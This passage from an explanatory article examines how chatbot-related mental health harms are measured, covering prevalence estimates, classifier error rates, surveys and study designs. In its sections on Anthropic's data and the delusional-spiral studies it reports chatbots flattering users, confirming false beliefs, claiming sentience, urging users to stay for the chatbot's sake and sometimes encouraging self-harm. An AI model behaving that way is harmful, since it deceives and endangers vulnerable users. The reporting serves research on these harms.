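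The figure also depends on what people use the chatbot for. About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those showed moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment, while about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle did. If none of the severe reality distortion occurred in conversations about software, the rate in all other conversations would be about 0.13%, compared with 0.076% overall. A company could therefore lower its published rate by attracting more programmers. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to differ substantially between companies, and they have released their prompts and rating scales so that others can run the same analysis. They estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe reality distortion, assuming that it behaves like Claude and has similar users.

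### The rise during 2025

Sharma and colleagues also found that disempowerment potential became more common between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. For this result they used a different set of data, more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps these for longer than ordinary conversations. The share with moderate or severe potential rose most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%.

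The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months, which a release alone would not explain. Among the conversations that users rated, relationships and other high-risk subjects became more common, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

Another explanation is that different people were giving ratings. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer users submit ratings to complain about errors. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 400 are complaints about errors. If the complaints disappear, the worrying conversations rise from 5% of the total to 8.3%, even though their number hasn't changed. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations, and they don't attribute the rise to any particular model. To do so,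 they would have needed a random sample of ordinary conversations from each month.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and to conversations in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. A company relying on user satisfaction would therefore miss the problem.

### Small errors in rare conditions

Both companies rely on classifiers, which miss some real cases and flag some people who aren't cases. When a condition is rare, the people flagged wrongly can outnumber those flagged correctly. OpenAI acknowledges this in a footnote that compares its problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test for such a disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

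Let p be the true prevalence and q the share of users that the classifier flags. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of true cases it flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of non-cases it correctly leaves alone. The flagged users are the true cases it catches plus the non-cases it flags by mistake:

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the true prevalence:

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

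The next table applies this formula to OpenAI's 0.07%. Its error rates are hypothetical, because OpenAI has published none for these classifiers. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it has already corrected the 0.07% for such errors. If it has, correcting the figure again would be wrong.

| Specificity | False flags per million non-cases | True prevalence if sensitivity is 80% | True prevalence if sensitivity is 50% |
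|---|---|---|---|
| 99.93% | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| 99.95% | 500 | 0.025% | 0.040% |
| 99.97% | 300 | 0.050% | 0.080% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 0.075% | 0.120% |

If the classifier has 80% sensitivity, 560,000 flagged users out of 800 million imply about 200,000 real cases at 99.95% specificity and about 600,000 at 99.99%. At 99.95%, about 400,000 of the flagged users would be false alarms, and the classifier would miss 40,000 real cases. If specificity were 99.93%, all 560,000 flags could be false alarms.

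Measuring specificity this precisely requires reviewing many conversations. A classifier with 99.95% specificity wrongly flags about five of every 10,000 non-cases, and one with 99.99% specificity wrongly flags about one. Clinicians who reviewed a few hundred random conversations would probably find no false flags from either classifier. They would need to review tens of thousands of random conversations, or a large sample of flagged conversations and enough unflagged ones to estimate how many cases the classifier missed.

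Heavy users may also be more likely to be wrongly counted as cases. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and a user counts as a case once any of their messages is flagged. Someone who sends ten messages a week has a 0.01% chance of being wrongly counted that week, while someone who sends 500 has a chance of about 0.5%. Psychosis would then seem more common among heavy users even if it wasn't. To find out whether risk rises with use, researchers therefore need separate error rates for light and heavy users.

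Anthropic published some checks on its classifiers. The screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations that had any moderate or severe rating and missed about a tenth. More than 95% of Claude Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a weak test for severe cases, because a conversation that the human rated moderate and the model rated severe counts as agreement. In a random sample of ordinary conversations, a model that rated everything "mild" would score even higher, since so few conversations are severe. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their rates as high-precision estimates.

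### From a week to a year

OpenAI's user percentages cover a single week, so the share over a year depends on how often the same people are counted again. In a fixed user base, 0.15% a week could mean anything from 0.15% a year, if the same people are counted every week, to 7.8%, if every week's users are different. With 800 million users, that is between 1.2 million and 62 million people.

The possibilities in between follow a simple rule:

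share over a year = weekly share × 52 ÷ average number of weeks in which an affected user shows signs

The annual figure is about 2% if affected users show signs in four weeks of the year on average, and 0.3% if they show signs in 26 weeks. Both extremes are unlikely, because some suicidal crises pass within days and others return for months.

People who stop using ChatGPT after a crisis are no longer counted as weekly users, so the count can leave out people with the worst outcomes, such as someone in a psychiatric ward without a phone.

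OpenAI could narrow the range considerably by publishing the number of different users flagged over a month, a quarter and a year, without revealing the content of any conversation. Its systems can already carry information from one chat to the next. Its May 2026 safety update introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious risk that ChatGPT can take into account in later conversations. But the company keeps these notes only for a limited time, so they would not be enough for an annual count.

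### What counts as a mental health conversation

Published figures for how often people discuss mental health with chatbots differ enormously. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) begins with two of them. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages, while Common Sense Media, a US organisation that studies children's use of media, reported that 72% of teenagers had used AI chatbots as companions. These figures are compatible because the first counts messages that suggest an emergency, while the second counts teenagers who have ever used a chatbot as a companion.

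McBain and colleagues applied two definitions to the same 620,699 conversations to find out how much the definition alone matters. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. A language model scored each one on how central mental health was, whether the user was seeking help, how much clinical language it contained, and how severe the distress was.

The conservative definition required a real, identifiable person explicitly asking for help with a psychological problem, and it matched 1,317 conversations, or 0.21%. The expansive definition covered any conversation that mentioned mental health, even in passing, and matched 30,394, or 4.90%. The second figure is 23 times the first, although the conversations and the classifier are the same. The expansive definition could include a novelist asking how to portray a depressed character, but the conservative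 one could not.

Classifier error adds to the uncertainty. McBain and colleagues compared the classifier with human reviewers on 370 conversations and found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%. At that specificity, the classifier wrongly flags 5% of conversations unrelated to mental health. That is slightly more than the 4.90% of all conversations it flagged, so the formula above gives a true prevalence of about zero.

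An estimate of zero can't be right, because 67% of the conversations the classifier flagged in the validation sample were about mental health. The published accuracy figures imply that about a tenth of that sample was about mental health and that the classifier flagged roughly 14% of the sample, nearly three times the share it flagged in the full collection. Either the sample was unusual or the yes-or-no label that the reviewers checked was broader than the expansive definition. Either way, the error rates can't simply be applied to the 4.90%. The confidence interval of 4.84% to 4.95% reflects only the chance involved in sampling conversations, so it is far too narrow to represent the full uncertainty.

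The human reviewers didn't always agree with each other. They gave the same answer for 94% of the conversations, but most conversations were obviously not about mental health. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.65.

McBain and colleagues recommend reporting three groups of conversations separately: those that suggest a crisis, those in which people seek help for a clinical problem, and broader ones about feelings and relationships. OpenAI's figures on psychosis and suicide belong in the first group. If another company published a single rate for all three, it would seem to have far more users in trouble than OpenAI, even if their users were identical.

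Severity thresholds have the same effect. At least 7,200 of the Claude conversations, about 0.5%, had moderate or severe reality distortion potential. Anthropic could accurately describe the problem as affecting one conversation in 200 if it counts moderate and severe cases, or one in 1,300 if it counts only severe ones.

### Distress is not the same as harm

Even with perfect classifiers and a full year of data, OpenAI's figures would include people in distress from any cause, many of whom would have been in distress without ChatGPT. Platformer cites an estimate from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US advocacy group, that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Some people with such thoughts use ChatGPT and tell it how they feel.

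The 0.15% is the share of ChatGPT users whose conversations in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the 12.6% is the share of young Americans who had any serious thoughts of suicide within a year. Because the figures differ in period, criteria and population, the gap between them doesn't show that ChatGPT users are unusually healthy.

The figures also don't measure how the chatbot responded. A user who confides a plan for suicide and is persuaded to call a friend counts the same toward the 0.15% as one who is given instructions for carrying it out. The figure could rise because ChatGPT had improved, if people trusted it more and therefore disclosed more. Sharma and colleagues suggest that users may have become more willing to disclose, as one possible reason signs of vulnerability increased in their own data.

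Some harm doesn't look like distress. The man in Østergaard's case report thought he could predict the stock market, and for much of that time his messages may have read like those of an enthusiastic amateur investor. Someone who gradually stops seeing friends may never mention it to the chatbot.

The figure for attachment is somewhat different, because nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it. But it is unclear whether the attachment harms the user. OpenAI defines the category by signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Such attachment would be harmful if the signs are accurate, but a conversation is poor evidence of how someone's marriage or job is going.

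OpenAI is in a better position than outsiders to investigate cause. The live comparisons it ran for GPT-5.1 were A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different groups of users, normally chosen at random. If OpenAI followed those groups for several weeks, it could see whether one model led to more signs of psychosis than the other. It would need very large groups. With 100,000 users in each, about 70 per group would show signs of psychosis or mania in any given week, and the two counts would often differ by a dozen by chance alone. OpenAI says its tests were relatively small, which is why its estimates of undesired replies had "wide error bars".

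### Counting what the chatbot does

A team at Microsoft has proposed leaving the user's state of mind out of the measurement. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, argue that nobody can detect psychological harm in a single message, because it depends on the person and may build up over many conversations. The chatbot's replies are all on record, though, and the company can change how the chatbot behaves. They therefore count eight risky behaviours. In four of them the chatbot claims to have human qualities: consciousness, a human life story, a body or emotions. In the others it:

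- asks the user to stay or return for its own sake
- presents itself as better than human company
- promises to agree with the user whatever the evidence
- helps the user to invade someone else's privacy.

To train a detector, the researchers wrote descriptions of each behaviour and had software generate conversations designed to provoke it. They ran these mainly on models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google, which produced 47,062 replies. Other language models labelled the replies, and a human checked a selection of 644. In the best detector, a simple statistical model picks out suspicious replies and a language model then judges only those, which is cheaper than having a large model read everything. A reply counts only if both agree.

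On human-labelled replies that the team had set aside for testing, the detector's precision averaged 0.86 across the eight behaviours, meaning that about one flag in seven was wrong. Its recall, or sensitivity, averaged 0.76, meaning that it missed about a quarter of the real instances.

Those results come from artificial conversations in which the behaviours were unusually common. Precision generally falls when real instances are rarer, because false flags make up a larger share of all flags. On a small sample of real conversations with the companion chatbot Replika, the estimated precision was 0.76. Role-play was a particular problem because Replika often narrates actions, such as giving the user a hug, and a language model working alone flagged 27% of its replies as claims to have a body. Whether a narrated hug counts as such a claim depends on the case definition, which more computing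 power won't settle.

The researchers sampled 10,066 replies from WildChat to represent ordinary traffic. They report that the two-stage detector flagged 1.5% of them, while the language model alone flagged 0.4%. These numbers are hard to reconcile, because the two-stage detector is supposed to flag only what the language model also flags. Even without this discrepancy, the 1.5% would not measure prevalence, because nobody checked how many instances the detector missed in these conversations.

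The method looks more useful for finding patterns within conversations. Akpinar and colleagues applied it to 6,237 chatbot replies in 705 conversations from the same group of users studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. It flagged at least one risky behaviour in 15% of the replies, and the flags came in runs. After asking a user to stay for its own sake, the chatbot was about seven times as likely as usual to do so again in its next reply. A company could use such runs, which are stronger evidence than a single flag, to identify conversations that are going wrong.

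The detector labels only the chatbot's replies, so it avoids labelling sensitive things that users have written. The company knows how many replies its chatbot sends, and can use that number as the denominator. Companies' figures would be comparable if they used the same definitions and each reported how accurate its detector was on its own traffic.

The list of eight behaviours has a large gap, however, because none directly covers flattering users or confirming what they already believe. Sharma and colleagues found that these are the main ways chatbots distort reality. The list includes promising to agree with a user regardless of the evidence, but a chatbot can tell a frightened user that the neighbours really are spying on him without making that promise. The list also omits dangerous replies to suicidal users. Akpinar and colleagues describe it as incomplete, and they chose the behaviours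 partly because a detector can recognise them in a single reply.

The published percentages also don't show whether any of these behaviours, occurring once or several times in a row, predicts harm. To find out, researchers would have to follow users over time and assess their health independently of their chats.

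## Why do heavy use and whole chat histories matter?

Researchers who follow users over time also need to record how much each person uses the chatbot, because the risk of harm may depend on it. Epidemiologists call this a dose-response relationship. Each extra hour may add the same risk, or use may add no risk until it passes a threshold.

Two imaginary services, C and D, each have 10 million users, who chat for an average of 30 minutes a day. On C, everyone chats for exactly 30 minutes. On D, 95% of users chat for 10 minutes and the other 5% for 410 minutes, or nearly seven hours.

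| | Service C | Service D |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily use | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Users above three hours a day | 0 | 500,000 (5%) |
| Extra cases a year if risk begins above three hours, at 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Extra cases a year if each daily minute adds a risk of 1 in a million | 300 | 300 |

In the last row, the dose-response relationship is a straight line from zero, so researchers need only the average. If there is a threshold, the average is misleading. The 500 cases average 50 per million across all of D's users, but the light users have no extra risk and the heavy users have an extra risk of 1,000 per million.

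Nobody has established the shape of this relationship for delusions or dependence, and the three-hour threshold is only an example. To establish the shape, researchers need to know how intensity of use varies across users, as well as the number of cases.

### Emotional use among the heaviest users

OpenAI has studied some of its heaviest users. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project with the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's public summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, gives the size as nearly 40 million "interactions". The nearest figure in the paper is 36 million classifications, about 12 per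 conversation.

The analysis concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Anyone among the top 1,000 voice users on any day, by number of messages, joined the heavy-use group and stayed in it. Phang and colleagues examined about 6,000 of them who spoke mostly English. For most classifiers, the typical heavy user showed the sign being measured in fewer than 1% of conversations. In the top tenth of users, the signs appeared regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average across even these heavy users would therefore hide the most emotional ones.

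OpenAI also surveyed voice users and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 from heavy users and 2,333 from a random comparison group. The two groups gave similar answers, though heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. The survey was a voluntary pop-up on the website, although voice mode was at first available only on phones. The researchers could compare survey answers with conversations for only about 400 people.

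Phang and colleagues also tracked heavy users for three months. Emotional signs held steady or declined in most of them but increased in a small group. They couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in these people's lives explained the increase, because OpenAI knew too little about them. Because the study defined heavy use by rank, it doesn't show how many people talk to ChatGPT for three hours a day.

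### A trial in which people chose how long to chat

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full the other half of the project, a four-week randomised trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

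Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use" (excessive or compulsive use). Participants who chatted for longer each day were lonelier and more dependent at the end of the month, socialised less, and had more problematic use. These differences were fairly small, but they remained after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores. The correlation between time spent chatting and the change in socialising was −0.217, so chatting time accounted for about 5% of the variation in that change.

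Participants decided for themselves how long to chat beyond the daily minimum, so this finding about heavy use did not come from the randomised part of the trial. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have chatted more and felt lonelier because of the breakup, and adjusting for their mood at the start would not remove that effect.

Participants chose how long to use the chatbot, which also complicates the comparison between voice and text. For the same amount of daily use, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users. But people given the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, against 4.35 for text, so six minutes was typical for that voice and fairly high for text. Comparing people with equal times therefore partly undoes the randomisation, because it matches typical users of the engaging voice with keener text users.

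Even the heaviest user in the trial averaged 27.65 minutes a day, less than the average on services C and D, so the trial can't show what happens at three hours a day. It also had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising fell slightly across the whole trial, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused both changes.

### Trials that randomised something else

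In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion chatbot every day for 21 days or to play word games instead. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. However, a trial this small could easily have missed a modest effect.

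In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised how hard the chatbot tried to form a relationship, which is a different kind of dose. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults had a short conversation with one of these versions every weekday.

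Attachment to the chatbot was strongest with the moderately warm version and weaker with the warmest, so a study that compared only the least and most warm versions would have missed the largest effect. After a month, the warmer versions had made no measurable difference to emotional or social health. But people who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics.

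The effects also changed over time. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was four points, while sadness at parting had grown. Tests based on single conversations would miss both changes. Kirk and colleagues had another 1,506 people talk to the chatbot only once, but they did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, so even this study does not settle what effect the amount of use has.

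An ethics committee probably wouldn't let researchers assign people to chat for seven hours a day. A company could more easily test the effect of cutting back, by reminding a random half of its heaviest users to take breaks and comparing the two halves. The comparison would have to include everyone who was sent the reminders, because the people who followed them might have been healthier to begin with.

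### Nineteen people who said they were harmed

The 19 people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* used chatbots far more than anyone in these trials was asked to. Their logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 20,600 per person. Participants in Fang and colleagues' month-long trial averaged roughly 300 messages each.

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a message might contain, such as a user's suicidal thoughts or a chatbot's claim to be sentient. They then used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, to score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, taking into account the three messages before it. Most codes counted as present at a score of 7 or higher, but the codes about harm required at least 9.

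To check the results, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves. The model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the humans. Reliability varied widely between codes, and the model's agreement with humans was barely better than chance (0.08) on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities. Two researchers also reviewed every message that the model had flagged, rejecting 12 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 51 of the 133 for violent thoughts.

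The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

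Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The researchers accept that romance may have kept people talking, or that people may have become romantic in conversations that were already going to be long. They couldn't determine which model nine participants had used, which the companies' records would normally show.

A larger problem is that everyone in the sample reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion. All 19 participants expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot and treated it as sentient. If heavy users who come to no harm do the same, neither behaviour is useful as a warning sign. The researchers say their codes describe what happened to these people and can't be used to distinguish delusional conversations from ordinary ones.

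Whole histories are still useful for testing chatbots. *DelusionEval* (2026) builds 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and checks how newer models behave when given them. The newer models still showed behaviours typical of the spirals. A test that begins with an empty conversation could miss these behaviours, but even *DelusionEval* doesn't show which of them lead to harm.

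### Adding users who came to no harm

A case-control study would supply the missing comparison. It starts with people who have been harmed (the cases) and compares their past exposure with that of people who haven't (the controls). With a company's full logs, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Write a case definition, find the users who meet it, and record when each person's harm began.
2. For each case, choose several controls at random from users of the same service who had not come to harm by that date.
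3. Compare what the cases and controls experienced before the date, ignoring everything after it.

Suppose a service with 10 million users has 500 cases in a year, and researchers choose 2,000 controls. They want to know whether harm is more common among people whose chatbot claimed to be sentient.

| Chatbot had claimed to be sentient | Cases | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 300 | 400 |
| No | 200 | 1,600 |

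odds ratio = (300 ÷ 200) ÷ (400 ÷ 1,600) = 6

Sixty percent of the harmed users had seen such a claim, compared with 20% of the controls, so seeing one is strongly associated with harm. The cases alone can't show this, because if 60% of the controls had seen one too, the odds ratio would be 1 and seeing the claim would not help predict harm.

Because the controls are a random sample, researchers can also estimate absolute risks. If 20% of controls saw the claim, then about 2 million of the service's users did too. The risk is 300 in 2 million, or 150 per million, among people who saw the claim, and 25 per million among those who didn't. Researchers can't do this calculation with chats donated by volunteers, since nobody knows how the volunteers differ from everyone else.

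The choice of controls depends on the question. Someone who exchanges 20,000 messages with a chatbot is more likely to see it claim to be sentient than someone who exchanges 200, so the odds ratio of 6 might partly reflect heavy use. To isolate the effect of the claim, researchers would choose controls who had used the chatbot about as much as the cases. They can't match the groups this way if they want to find out whether heavy use itself is dangerous, because they would have removed the difference in use that they need to study.

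The case definition also has to be independent of the pattern under study. If a classifier identifies delusions partly by looking for talk of sentient chatbots, the two will appear linked even if they aren't. Evidence from outside the chats, such as hospital records, would avoid this.

The 19-user study calls for companies to share anonymised data on harmful events, including borderline ones that didn't end in reported harm, which would help identify early warning signs. But users in borderline cases are unusual too, so the data would also need to include ordinary users chosen at random.

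### Does distress come first?

Even in a well-designed case-control study, heavy chatbot use may be linked to distress without causing it. Distressed people may turn to chatbots (reverse causation), or something else, such as a divorce, may lead to both distress and heavy use (confounding).

Heavy chatbot use and depression can be strongly associated even if chatbots harm nobody. Among 1,000 people, for example, 100 might be depressed for reasons unrelated to chatbots. If 20% of the depressed people and 5% of the others become heavy users, there will be 65 heavy users, 20 of them depressed. Depression would then affect 31% of heavy users and 9% of everyone else, making it more than three times as common among heavy users.

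The OpenAI and MIT studies give an example of self-selection. In an early sample of about 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, most emotional signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when researchers randomly assigned trial participants to voice or text, text conversations contained more emotional signs on average. Phang and colleagues conclude that people looking for emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Participants who socialised less at the start of the trial also tended to use ChatGPT more during it, though the correlation was very weak (−0.09).

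Surveying the same people repeatedly can show which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the surveys were four months apart and that 979 people completed all four. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for company by the next, and people who increased such use then tended to feel more isolated. On a broader measure of social connection, less connected people also turned to chatbots, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The evidence for reverse causation, in which isolation leads to chatbot use, is therefore more consistent than the evidence that chatbot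 use leads to isolation. Folk and Dunn urge caution about all of these results because their analyses were exploratory.

The Character.AI survey, *Living with AI Companions*, provides weaker evidence about the order of events. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others and had lower well-being. But the researchers measured all three at the same time, and engagement a year earlier did not directly predict well-being. Intensive users were also less likely to answer the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction can't account for differences they didn't measure.

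Dated logs would give a much finer timeline than surveys four or twelve months apart. Researchers could compare each user's weeks of heavy use with the same person's weeks of light use. This controls for stable differences between people, such as personality or a family history of psychosis, but not for events such as a divorce during a heavy week. Even when heavy use comes before a user's first strange messages, it may not have caused the illness, because chatting all night may itself be an early sign of mania.

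*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) notes that earlier evidence had not shown whether chatbots amplify delusional beliefs or whether those beliefs would have developed anyway. It argues that telling the two apart requires fitting statistical models of both possibilities to real chat logs.

### Learning from changes to the chatbot

Companies change their chatbots for reasons unrelated to any one user's mood. These changes give researchers natural experiments, in which an outside event changes people's exposure much as a trial would. If signs of delusion rose among existing users in the days after GPT-4o became more sycophantic in April 2025, reverse causation would be a poor explanation, because those users hadn't chosen the update.

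But something else, such as exams or alarming news, might have happened in the same week. A staggered launch, in which some users get a feature before others, helps to rule this out. In the invented example below, a company introduces memory in one group of countries in May and in another in July. The figures show how many users per 100,000 had signs of delusion.

| | April | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
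| Countries that received memory in May | 70 | 90 | +20 |
| Countries still waiting | 68 | 73 | +5 |

estimated effect = 20 − 5 = 15 per 100,000

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the new feature, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier months, and whether the second group also shows a rise after July. They should include everyone who was offered the feature, because people who choose to switch it on may already be more attached to the chatbot.

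Outsiders have tried similar methods with public data. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) matched Reddit users who engaged with companion chatbots to similar users who didn't, then compared changes in the two groups' posts. Munira and Manikonda (2026), in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, linked each of 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character.AI to the app version available that day, and found that some versions attracted harsher reviews. But a company can change the model on its servers without releasing a new app, so the version number doesn't reliably show which model users were talking to. The researchers who surveyed Character.AI users also had no record of changes to the model, so they couldn't assess whether any had affected their results.

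Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, examined 30 occasions on which companies altered or withdrew a chatbot that people used for company, including OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025. In related Reddit communities, expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling rose immediately afterwards. The rise may be partly due to how the researchers chose the events, because they included changes short of a complete loss only if there was already evidence that users had reacted badly. Distressed people may also have posted more than usual, or joined the discussion for the first time. Company logs could show whether the same people became more distressed, but this would still measure the harm of losing a companion, which may be quite different from the harm of using one.

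One of these events could allow a sharper test. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat by late November. Researchers could compare users just below the age limit with those just above it, who are probably similar but kept their access. The company's records could identify both groups and show how heavily each person had used the service before the ban. But the younger users' open-ended chats end with the ban, so researchers would need surveys or health records to find out how they fared afterwards.

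## What can researchers measure without the companies?

Without a company's permission, researchers can run surveys, search hospital notes, collect chats that users choose to share, and test chatbots with simulated users. Surveys come closest to supplying the denominator because they can cover every chatbot at once and include people who don't use any, who are missing from company records.

### Why one survey found 2.7% and another 34%

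Two surveys published in autumn 2026 asked young people whether they had used AI for mental health support. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2.7% of 24,132 students in England, mostly aged 11 to 18, had used AI this way in the past year. *One in Three Young Adults Turn to AI Chatbots* (Neuroscience News, 2026) describes a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, of whom 34% had done so at some point in their lives.

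The difference between "past year" and "ever" explains little of this. Among the Americans, 27% had used a chatbot this way in the past month and 34% had done so at some point, so their figure for the past year must lie between the two.

Age and date explain more of the difference between surveys. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (2025) reports on a survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, conducted in almost the same months as the English one. In it, 13.1% reported turning to generative AI for advice or help at times when they felt sad, nervous or angry. Among respondents over 18 the share was 22.2%, according to Scimex's *Young people are using AI for mental health advice*. The research organisation RAND repeated the survey that November, and its *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) gives the new overall figure as 19.2%.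 RAND's description of the second survey adds "stressed" to the list of feelings. If the question also changed, the extra word may explain some of the rise.

| Who answered | When | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in England, mostly 11 to 18 | February to May 2025 | AI as a source of mental health support in the past year | 2.7% |
| Americans aged 12 to 21 | February and March 2025 | Advice or help from AI when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
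| Those over 18 in the same survey | February and March 2025 | The same | 22.2% |
| Americans aged 12 to 21 | November 2025 | Advice or help from AI when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Americans aged 18 to 24 | Published November 2026 | Any use of a chatbot for mental health support | 34% |

If use among the over-18s grew as fast as use overall, it would have risen from 22.2% to about 33% by November 2025. That is close to 34%, though the match is partly luck because the questions differ. Age and date could therefore explain most of the difference between 13.1% and 34%.

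Differences in age and country account for less of the gap between 2.7% and 13.1%. The American respondents were somewhat older, but the Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* reports that 25% of nearly 11,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales had turned to chatbots for mental health support. That is about nine times the 2.7% in the other British survey, which is evidently too large a difference to be explained by how interested the teenagers were in chatbots.

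The most likely reason for the lower figure is the question's wording. The English school survey asked students where they had gone for mental health support, and listed AI alongside websites, friends and specialist services. A fourteen-year-old who had asked ChatGPT how to stop worrying about an exam might not have counted that as mental health support. Okechukwu and colleagues note that many other surveys ask what people use AI for, and that their own approach may have given a lower figure.

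The samples also differ. RAND used panels recruited at random from US households, while the English survey used schools that volunteered, most of them in Oxfordshire and Liverpool. A quarter of the students who agreed to take part never reached the question about AI. Students answered during the school day, so the survey missed anyone who had stopped going to school, which is a serious gap in a study of withdrawal.

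Survey results for adults vary just as much. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* lists results from 5% to 49%, and cites a review in which estimates ran from 3% to 70% of AI users. Surveys that ask only about chatbot use in general are easier to interpret, because respondents don't have to decide what counts as support. A Pew survey cited in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* found that 64% of American teenagers had used a chatbot and 28% used one daily.

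### Psychosis risk among frequent users

Surveys can also ask about symptoms. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) analysed 952 survey responses from Americans aged 18 to 25, collected in July 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. On a screening questionnaire, 28% reported enough distressing symptoms to be classed as at elevated risk of psychosis, which justifies a proper assessment but is not a diagnosis.

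People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI, but those who had tried it used it more often. Of these elevated-risk users, 22% used it several times a day, compared with 10% of low-risk users, and 46.5% regarded an AI system as a therapist, compared with 22% of low-risk users. The length of a typical session did not differ significantly between the two groups.

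The researchers also wrote statements about delusion-like experiences. Some described paranoid or grandiose thoughts about AI, and others described using AI in ways that reinforced such thoughts. Among people at elevated risk, between 13.3% and 30.7% agreed with each statement. These percentages are hundreds of times higher than OpenAI's 0.07%, but they come from a high-risk group, cover any past experience, and count anyone who ticked "agree".

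The survey took place once, so it can't show whether frequent use came before the symptoms. Of the 113 people who used AI several times a day, 47% were at elevated risk, compared with 26% of less frequent users. A difference this large could by itself make psychosis more common among frequent users.

### How well people remember their own use

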